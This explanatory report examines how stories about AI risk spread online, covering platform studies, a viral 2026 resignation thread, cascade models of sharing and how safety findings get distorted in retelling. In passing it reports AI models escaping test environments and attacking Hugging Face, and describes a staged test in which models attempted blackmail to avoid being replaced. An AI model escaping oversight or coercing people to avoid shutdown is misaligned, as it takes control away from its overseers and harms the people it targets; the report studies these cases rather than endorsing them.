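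On Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, attention to AI comes in bursts. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) covers 17 communities from January 2025 to August 2026. Posts about the Chinese model DeepSeek peaked when its R1 version came out, then fell to a low, steady level. Posts about Grok, xAI's chatbot, jumped when a new version appeared and again during a scandal over sexualised images of children. Posts about Claude, by contrast, rose in early 2026 and stayed high, with further spikes.

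The researchers also distinguished people who react to the news itself from people who join in after accounts they follow post about it. Communities that responded strongly to DeepSeek's release did not always spread the discussion much among their own members. So a sudden rise in posts about an AI story can mean that thousands of people saw the same headline, with little spread from user to user.

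Bluesky has a reputation for hating AI. When its developers released Attie, an AI tool for building custom feeds, it became the second-most-blocked account on the platform, according to *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026). Based on interviews with 20 users of Bluesky and Mastodon, a similar network, the paper argues that people don't divide simply into supporters and opponents when they judge particular uses of AI.

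Chinese posts differ in tone. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), about 15% of posts concerned the future of humans and AI, and this topic had the largest share of positive posts, 33.8%.

There seems to be no comparable count for X, the platform where the extinction argument is most visible. Anthis and colleagues' tweet data ends in April 2023 because Twitter then closed the system researchers had used to collect posts. *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (2025) found mostly negative posts, with activity peaking around image generation and copyright, but it covers only discussion of libraries. Free Systems says extinction risk is discussed much more on X than in videos, which is plausible, but its study didn't measure X.

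An average view count for posts on X might also mislead, because resignation posts by AI safety researchers have drawn anywhere from about 1 million to more than 100 million views (Fortune, 2026).

### What people make, see and argue about

YouTube's chief executive reported that more than a million channels had used the platform's AI tools in a single month, according to a BBC article summarised in Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026). *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that a detector made by GPTZero flagged 42% of the LinkedIn posts it scanned as AI-written, against 18% across all the platforms it covered. GPTZero sells AI detection, so it benefits from high numbers. These figures cover posts made with AI on any subject, so they don't show which stories about AI people tell on LinkedIn.

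*Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by Kapwing, a video-editing company, in which 59% of the 10,742 videos that TikTok showed to new accounts were AI-generated junk. The rate on YouTube Shorts was about a third of that. A new account has no history, so these videos reflect the platform's choices more than the viewer's. The high share of such clips on TikTok could help explain why memes lead the Free Systems table, though an established user's feed may look quite different.

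In education communities on Reddit, posts about AI tended to draw more comments when their theme was more negative. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (Yüce, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 250,000 AI-related posts and comments from 26 of these communities into 17 themes. The rank correlation between how positive a theme was and how many comments its posts drew was −0.72, where −1 would mean that ranking the themes from most to least negative also ranked them from most to fewest comments. Career anxiety was an exception. Teachers' practical posts about planning lessons with AI were common but rarely got more than 50 votes, while the post with the most votes, 22,888, explained how to catch students who cheat with AI.

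The same can happen on TikTok. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes an edited compilation about Grok's use in making non-consensual deepfakes that got more than 2.2 million likes. One video doesn't show a general pattern, but this one fits the Reddit result. People who scroll without opening the comments may think the public enjoys AI and miss the resentment that commenters express.

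The table sets out which stories lead on each channel and what the researchers counted.

| Channel | What they counted | Leading stories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok and YouTube, 2026 | Views | Memes, then career tips; stolen art leads the complaints | Free Systems |
| English-language news, 2022–2024 | Articles reporting a harm | Economic harm and deception | Allaham and colleagues |
| TikTok and Reddit on health AI, 2022–2024 | Posts made | Emotional support and companionship | Zhou and colleagues |
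| Reddit education communities, 2022–2026 | Comments per post | Teachers' frustration and disputes about cheating | Yüce and colleagues |
| Bluesky communities, 2025–2026 | Posts made | New models and company scandals | Huynh and colleagues |

The extinction-risk narrative leads in none of these rows, but totals gathered over months don't show how unevenly its views are spread over time. If the 3-to-1 ratio holds for views, all the extinction videos in the Free Systems sample together had about 40 million views (2% of 2 billion). *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Coxon's single post drew more than 110 million views on X. The two totals aren't equivalent, because a view on X can be a glance at a few lines of text, but the post may have put the argument on more screens than months of videos did.

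## Why a few AI warnings spread far more widely than the rest

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, posted seven messages on X explaining why he had just resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to the technology blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

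More senior people had left AI companies with similar warnings, and X had shown their posts to far fewer people.

### What Coxon said

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to move fast, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. In an interview the next day for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he made a milder claim than "neither company is acting responsibly". He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that racing would force companies to cut corners.

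Coxon's most alarming claim was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger's personal estimate was a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade", meaning by 2036 rather than 2030.

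Other insiders agree with Coxon, but "some of the people building AI" would have fitted the evidence better than "the people building AI." Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, guesses that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, though perhaps not a majority. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

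### Four warnings and their view counts

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led the team responsible for controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that by August about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI at OpenAI remained. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had led a team researching safeguards, and warned that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the view counts of their posts with Coxon's.

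A warning can spread without anyone resigning. On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, posted a 5,000-word essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on X. Fortune republished it the next day as *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). That version opens with February 2020, when only a few people were worried about a distant virus, and Shumer thought AI was at the same stage.

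| Warning | Posted | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| "Something Big Is Happening" | February 2026 | 65 million in two days, later more than 80 million |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | 115 million by the next day, 169 million by 13 September |

The reported view counts for Shumer's essay are consistent with one another. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a newsletter post, gives 20 million views in the first 24 hours and 65 million after two days. A *New York* magazine column reproduced in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) gives 73 million as of Thursday morning, and Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening* gives more than 80 million.

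The reported view counts all seem to come from the counter that X displays on the post, so they don't confirm one another. The *New York* columnist called X's metrics "not-always-reliable". Even if the counter is right, few of the 80 million views can have lasted the 20 minutes or so it takes to read 5,000 words.

The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, MPR News, 2026), but that figure is a count of views, not people.

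Shumer's essay was not an extinction warning. He told CNBC that his core message was that working people should start using AI. In their reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accepted that AI can complete time-intensive tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and conclusions irresponsible. Shumer's essay is still a useful comparison because it spread in the same month that Sharma's post got about a million views.

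### How a small difference becomes a 28-fold gap

Coxon's post got about 28 times as many views as Leike's, but a simple cascade model shows why it need not have been 28 times as persuasive.

Suppose each view of a post leads, on average, to *R* further views, because some viewers share it and other people see what they shared. If the post starts with *S* views, those lead to *S* × *R* more, which lead to *S* × *R*², and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total is

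*S* + *SR* + *SR*² + … = *S* ÷ (1 − *R*)

When *R* is 0.90, the total is ten times the starting audience. Leike's 6.1 million views would fit an *R* of 0.90 and a starting audience of 610,000. The table keeps the starting audience at 610,000 and changes only *R*.

| *R* | Total ÷ starting audience | Total views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 6.1 million |
| 0.95 | 20 | 12.2 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 61 million |
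| 0.9964 | 278 | 169 million |

From the first row to the last, views increase 28-fold while *R* rises by only 11%. When *R* is close to 1, tiny changes in it have a large effect on views. If *R* for the post in the last row were 0.996 instead of 0.9964, the post would get 25 times as many views as Leike's instead of 28 times, or about 17 million fewer.

*R* is the chance that a viewer shares the post multiplied by the number of views each share brings. If one viewer in 1,000 shares it and each share brings 900 views, *R* is 0.90. At 996 views per share, *R* is 0.996, even though the post is the same and viewers are no more likely to share it. The extra 96 views might come from sharers who have more followers, or from a ranking system that shows each share to slightly more people.

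The share rates point the same way. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts for its million views, a share rate of 0.5%. Coxon's had 164,000 for 169 million, or just under 0.1%, so people who saw Sharma's post were about five times as likely to repost it. The comparison is rough, since a post usually reaches its author's keenest followers first and its share rate falls as it spreads to strangers. Still, these figures don't suggest that Coxon's viewers found his post unusually worth sharing.

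### Where real feeds depart from the model

The model gets the timing badly wrong. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* reports that Coxon's post got nearly 76 million views overnight, 45% of the 169 million it had five days later. With *R* fixed at 0.9964, a cascade needs about 166 rounds of sharing to reach that percentage. If "overnight" means twelve hours, each round would have lasted only about four minutes.

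Much more likely, *R* was well above 1 for the first few hours, so that each round was bigger than the last, and then fell as the post ran out of interested people who had not seen it. A real cascade also gains new starting audiences along the way, for instance when a television programme covers the post. X's ranking can also show a post to strangers without anyone sharing it, so some views are not part of any chain of shares.

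Because of these departures, 0.9964 can't be treated as a measurement of Coxon's thread. Small differences near 1 still matter, though, because a post whose value stays just above 1 for an extra hour can end up with many times the views of one whose value doesn't.

### Testing the explanations

Commentators have offered several reasons for the thread's success, and the comparison cases help to sort them.

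Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" is stronger than Leike's complaint about shiny products, but research on moral-emotional language finds that each such word increases shares by only 13% to 20%. Even at 20%, Coxon would have needed about 18 more such words than Leike to get 28 times the shares, and his first post has only 36 words. Fear doesn't explain the difference either. Lambert thinks that "fear sells" was crucial, but Sharma also told people the world was in peril and got only a million views.

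paddo credits the replies. After earlier resignations, senior people still at the companies mostly kept quiet, but this time several agreed in public. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and his colleague Samuel Marks also backed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the moment "calls for extreme caution". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, meaning that people voice an opinion they had kept private once they see others voicing it.

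The timing is consistent with insiders' endorsements having helped Coxon's thread spread. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, Benton after about three and a half hours and Marks after about six, according to the publication times encoded in X's post identification numbers. All three wrote while the thread was still spreading rapidly, but they may also have replied because it was already drawing attention. And Shumer's essay passed 65 million views in two days without any company's safety lead confirming it, so endorsement by insiders isn't necessary for that kind of reach.

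Coxon's personal sacrifice explains less of the thread's spread than it seems to, because his Axios interview about it took place the day after he posted, when the period of fastest spread had already passed. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. ContentGrip thinks this helped his credibility, and it probably did.

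That summer, models from OpenAI coordinated to escape a secure testing environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, and their developers did not notice at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's and Meta's systems had also got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck for years on damp ground, and says the ground was dry by September. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports a similar explanation from colleagues at Fortune, who also point to growing worry about data centres and jobs.

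This explanation fits Leike and Sharma, who both resigned before the incidents, but it fits two other cases less well. In July 2026, after the OpenAI escape, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies called on the US government, in an open letter, to back tools for deliberately pacing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders were among them. The letter did not spread as Coxon's thread did, perhaps because a joint letter about policy tools makes a duller story than one person quitting. Shumer's essay did spread widely, but it took off five months before the escape. The incidents may have been necessary for an extinction warning to reach this many people, but they aren't enough to predict which warning will spread.

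Press coverage also helped. paddo reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread went up, so journalists and readers had something to cite at once. Appearing in a major newspaper guarantees some attention, but not this much. Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google in the *New York Times* in 2023, and Lichtenberg counts that among the warnings that had less effect. Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI, described in 10News' *AI safety shake-up*, came as a guest essay in the same paper in February 2026.

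Advocates could have given the thread a larger starting audience. According to paddo, sceptics found that three accounts concerned with AI policy had shared it with comments within 15 minutes. In the cascade model, tripling the starting audience triples the total. The remaining gap of about ninefold would then require an *R* of 0.989 instead of 0.9964. So early promotion could have mattered a lot, but it would not have been nearly enough by itself. Politicians got involved later. Senator Bernie Sanders's post, which Lambert links to, went up about 15 hours after the thread, which had probably already passed 76 million views by then.

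None of these explanations fits all four cases. Some combination might, but with four cases and at least six explanations, almost any account can be made to fit.

### How much of it was luck?

Researchers can test how much luck matters only by letting the same item compete for attention several times. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

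Researchers built a website where 14,341 people, most of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads measured how appealing each song was when nobody could copy anyone else. The researchers randomly assigned the other visitors to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many people in their world had already downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so if quality alone decided success, all eight should have ended up with the same hits.

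In an experiment with 48 songs, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so when people could see download counts, and the most popular songs differed between separate groups of listeners. "Lockdown", by 52 Metro, ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one group that saw the counts and 40th in another. Listing the songs in order of downloads, instead of scattering them across the page, increased both the inequality and the unpredictability. A feed that puts posts with many reactions at the top resembles the ordered list more than the scattered one.

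Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts told visitors that the least popular songs were the most popular. This made many of those songs more popular, although the very best songs recovered over time. The experiment is the most direct evidence that an artificial early push can have lasting but limited effects.

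Applied to AI warnings, the experiment suggests that a clear and dramatic post by an insider had a much better chance of spreading than a dull one, and that several such posts were probably good enough to spread as widely as Coxon's did. Sharma's might have got 100 million views in February instead, and commentators would now be explaining why the phrase "the world is in peril" was bound to succeed. The comparison isn't exact, because resignations don't compete side by side on a web page and events between February and September changed what people were ready to hear. But it is a good reason to distrust explanations that make the outcome look inevitable.

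### Who pays to spread stories about AI

Some groups try to rely less on luck by paying for an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Its paid collaboration with one YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

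The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen established creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of what they made in that time deal with AI's effects on society. Content about automation at work counts toward that share, and one fellow, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly talks about jobs.

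Sponsored creators don't always agree with their sponsors either. Hank Green, who made the paid episode for ControlAI, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and he has interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship. Viewers can take a sponsor into account if they know about it. They are less likely to know that a fellowship set a quota for a creator's videos, especially if the creator already covered AI.

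These groups also teach packaging. At the fellowship's closing event, Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, described one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first, but after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail from deep in the company's research paper, it got 10 million views. This is one creator's account, and the video might have picked up anyway. But a title can change how many people click, and near the threshold in the cascade model, a small change in clicks is enough to turn a flop into a hit.

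Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back super PACs that want to keep restrictions on AI to a minimum. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These committees call people who warn about AI catastrophe "doomers" and accuse them of impeding American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has started his own super PAC. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives no figure for what the committees spend online, so its report doesn't show which side pays creators more.

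The warning side also has financial ties to an AI company, Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and both invested early in Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), a Washington Examiner story from the week after Coxon's thread, covers these ties. They are a reason to want disclosure, but neither they nor Meta's money can show that a particular warning or reassurance is false.

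### Was Coxon's thread a campaign?

Within a week of the thread, theories about who was behind it ranged from a coordinated media operation to a Chinese psychological operation, according to Gazetteer SF's *What should we make of the AI doomsday campaign?* (2026). The evidence for these theories varies widely.

The arrangement with the *Wall Street Journal* is well established, and anyone leaving a company with something to say might make a similar one. Lambert describes the launch as "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon told groups of AI safety advocates about his plan beforehand, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert calls normal practice. He also notes that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar warning on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which made the launch look like a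 well-run operation. He thinks politicians then took up an issue that was already gaining attention, and that nobody involved, including Coxon, knew the thread would spread so far.

A more serious claim is that Coxon had help from a public relations firm. In late September the media company Pirate Wires reported that DEY., which represents many prominent AI safety figures, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any third party. It also reported that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares, another prominent safety advocate, that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe's *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), on the conservative forum Free Republic, preserves Pirate Wires's post. The claims rest on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, Coxon misled people about the help he had, and the firm knew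 of his plans in advance. But they wouldn't show that the firm wrote the thread or could have made it spread.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects the extinction argument, makes the broadest case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He notes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology". The college has reportedly taken money from funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and counts AI among the greatest dangers. Goertzel also says Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme at Moskovitz's foundation, but concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public.

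If this is right, Coxon was worried about AI before he joined either company, which undercuts the story of a programmer who takes a fresh look at his work and panics. But it doesn't show that a donor planned his resignation four years later, and Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. None of this bears on the statements of Hubinger, Benton and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic when they made them.

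A coordinated campaign can still depend on luck. Advocates coordinate all the time and mostly get modest results, such as the 8,000 views on ControlAI's channel. If the methods behind Coxon's launch could reliably produce 169 million views, someone would have used them on Sharma's resignation in February.

### What politicians and company leaders did

Politicians reacted quickly. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Sanders said he would pursue a law to pause advanced AI development, and he arranged a private Senate briefing for 16 September with Hinton and two other speakers. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP called for a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. City AM's *Anthropic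 researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson saying no country could tackle the risks alone. *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, from the American consumer group Public Citizen, connects the resignation with earlier departures.

ContentGrip calls the thread "one high-visibility input rather than the sole cause" of this response, and that seems right. Sanders had been preparing his bill before Coxon posted, and Senator Richard Blumenthal was separately demanding answers from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. The thread's clearest effect was on when politicians spoke and which ones did. Lichtenberg found no comparable response from both parties after four earlier warnings, and Cruz probably wouldn't have commented that week without the thread. A comment, a briefing and a promise of a bill also take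 little effort compared with passing a law.

The companies' leaders acted within days. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slowing AI development and for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could agree to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal to some degree. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Some people thought the executives were seeking favourable regulation. Another explanation is that the executives were frightened too, and both explanations are equally hard to rule out from outside.

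Amodei went on CNN on 13 September and, paddo reports, said that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. Amodei's essay starts from two things that had worried Coxon, AI that improves itself and the attack on Hugging Face. But Coxon had written that the situation might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. Someone who saw only the CNN remark could easily conclude that Anthropic's chief executive supported a ban.

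## How safety findings change as they are retold

Amodei's CNN remark was only one step removed from his essay, yet the two differed. A finding about AI safety often goes through four or five steps, from a technical report to an announcement, a news story, a video and a friend's summary of the video. Psychologists have studied this process in small-scale experiments in which people pass on information about other risks.

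### Passing a warning down a line

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, passed from person to person. They set up 15 chains of people and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six press articles with differing views of the chemical, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. They recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

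In one typical chain of conversations, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all three distorted. People also added seven pieces of their own, two of which lasted to the end. People in different chains forgot different things, so one chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. By the tenth person, on average, 87% of what people in one chain were still discussing did not appear in another.

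Worrying statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. The researchers estimated from fitted curves that the tenth person made about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. An account that began with ten of each would end with two or three negative statements and one positive one.

This didn't happen with every speaker. People who were less worried about triclosan tended to pass on a more reassuring version, though the link was weak (a correlation of 0.25). In the team's computer simulations, an initially unconcerned group made a balanced message reassuring, and a worried group made it alarming. If that is right, the same METR report could become frightening in one online community and reassuring in another.

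Listeners' own views also moved towards the slant of what they heard. The size of that shift is uncertain because almost nobody knew of triclosan beforehand, so the researchers had to estimate people's starting views from a question about chemicals in food and cosmetics.

### Going back to the original

Jagiello and Hills tested whether the original information could correct a distorted message. They used 14 chains of eight people, with half the chains writing about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. Each chain split in two at the sixth position, where one person saw only the fifth person's message and another also read the four articles.

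Rereading the articles made the messages more accurate. People who saw the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who didn't. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still much more negative than the messages at the start, and not detectably less negative than messages from people who hadn't seen the articles. That last comparison included only seven messages from each group, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

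The University of Warwick, where the researchers worked, announced that the original information had "virtually no effect" on people's increasingly negative outlook. That sentence fairly summarizes the tone of the messages but omits that accuracy improved.

Jagiello and Hills chose nuclear energy as an example of a "dread" risk, one that people see as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. About 74% of statements in the nuclear chains were negative, compared with 65% in the food chains, where negativity did not detectably grow from person to person. The researchers' statistics don't quite support their conclusion that alarm grows faster for dreaded subjects, because a direct test found no difference between the two topics in how negativity changed along the chain. The extinction-risk narrative has all four features of a dread risk, but neither experiment was about AI.

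Unlike a retelling in conversation, a repost copies the original word for word, so these losses should affect quote posts, videos and summaries much more than plain reposts.

### Exaggeration before the first share

A claim can be wrong before anyone retells it online. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, the scientific papers behind them, and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper. For example, a press release might state that wine causes a disease when the paper reported only that wine drinkers have more of it.

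Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study, under the same title, with press releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
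| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Human claims from animal or cell studies | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The result for advice disappeared in the repeat study, perhaps because sensible additions, such as a reminder not to eat too much chocolate, counted as exaggeration. The other two results held up well. In the 2011 data, roughly seven in ten of the news stories that exaggerated a causal claim followed a press release that had already exaggerated it. This doesn't prove that the releases misled journalists, who might have made the same mistakes from the papers alone, but journalists mostly work from press releases.

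Universities may exaggerate because they expect more coverage. Neither study detected a gain in coverage, although Bratton and colleagues cite Dutch research in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

Caveats don't seem to put journalists off either. In Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues' *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), which added releases from scientific journals, 63% of releases with a caveat about cause and effect got coverage, against 47% of those without one. When the release had such a caveat, 46% of news stories included one, compared with 10% when it didn't. Only 14% of the releases had one. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported that causal overstatements in press releases fell after the first study, so press officers may have learned from this work.

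AI companies often announce findings about their own models, so the researchers and the press release writers work for the same company, and there may be no peer-reviewed paper to check the announcement against. The choice of emphasis matters. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance of generative AI* reports an experiment on AI health advice in which coverage that stressed risks raised people's sense of danger much more than describing the AI as a professional model lowered it.

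### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for its Claude 4 models, describing their abilities and safety tests. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage that drew the most attention. Testers had let Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it, along with compromising information about that engineer, and the model often attempted blackmail.

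Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. The study's highlights, which beSpacific reposted in *Agentic Misalignment*, include several qualifications: the companies were hypothetical, the models had only harmless business goals, and the models turned against their employers "in at least some cases", when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goal.

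The qualifications went missing at different points:

- TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) told readers that the behaviour was "not an anomaly" and that Anthropic had found it consistently across the 16 models. "Consistently" can mean that every developer's models did it at least once, which is true, or that they did it nearly every time, which is a much stronger claim. TechTalks also quoted Anthropic's word "sometimes", so a careful reader could work out the difference.
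- The headline of Analytics Vidhya's *AI Will Blackmail, Snitch, Even Kill For Its Hidden Agendas* dropped the staged setting, the lack of alternatives, the word "some" and Anthropic's name. It also added the "hidden agendas", although the fictional companies had assigned the models their goals. The article underneath uses "can" instead of "will" and explains that no real people were involved, but in a feed many people see only the headline.
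- Drew Spartz's video title, with "murder" in place of "blackmail", dropped the main finding altogether.

The change from "can" to "will" matters because a staged test measures only how often a model misbehaves in the scenario, not how often such situations arise. The chance of blackmail in a real deployment is roughly the chance that the deployment resembles the test, multiplied by how often the model resorts to blackmail in the test. As a hypothetical example, if a model did so in half its trials, and one deployment in a million resembled the scenario, we would expect one case per two million deployments.

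According to Analytics Vidhya, models did harmful things even after testers specifically asked them not to, so it would also be wrong to say that the researchers simply told the models to blackmail people. The test is good evidence that models from many developers can behave this way without being asked to.

### "Too dangerous to release"

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Through a programme named Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners to find flaws in their own software. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers had been most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits, meaning ways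 of taking advantage of them, and combine those into complete attacks.

Anthropic did not plan to offer this model to everyone. But in the announcement, which Willison quotes, it said its eventual goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale" once it had safeguards that blocked the most dangerous outputs.

Three days later, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had said the model was so good at hacking that it was "too dangerous to release". The BBC subtitled its podcast episode *Mythos* (BBC, 2026) "The AI model that's 'too powerful' for public release". Both phrases imply a lasting ban, but Anthropic had described a delay while it built safeguards and its partners fixed their software. By October, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), qualifying security professionals could apply for access to a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

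The number of flaws changed too. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that Anthropic claimed at launch that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), published the same month, gave the launch claim as "tens of thousands of bugs." The total did grow, and by June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, but that count came from their later work and was not part of the launch claim.

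Britain's AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. Its summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving fast. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* kept the important caveat that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks.

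The fullest check, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) from the research group Epoch AI, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, which most short versions of the story had merged. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found Mythos Preview clearly ahead of the trend, by about seven months (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months).

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so part of the rise may reflect more searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

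### Reassuring versions

Epoch AI's conclusion has two halves, and people who thought the fears overblown could quote only the second. Their short versions also lost conditions.

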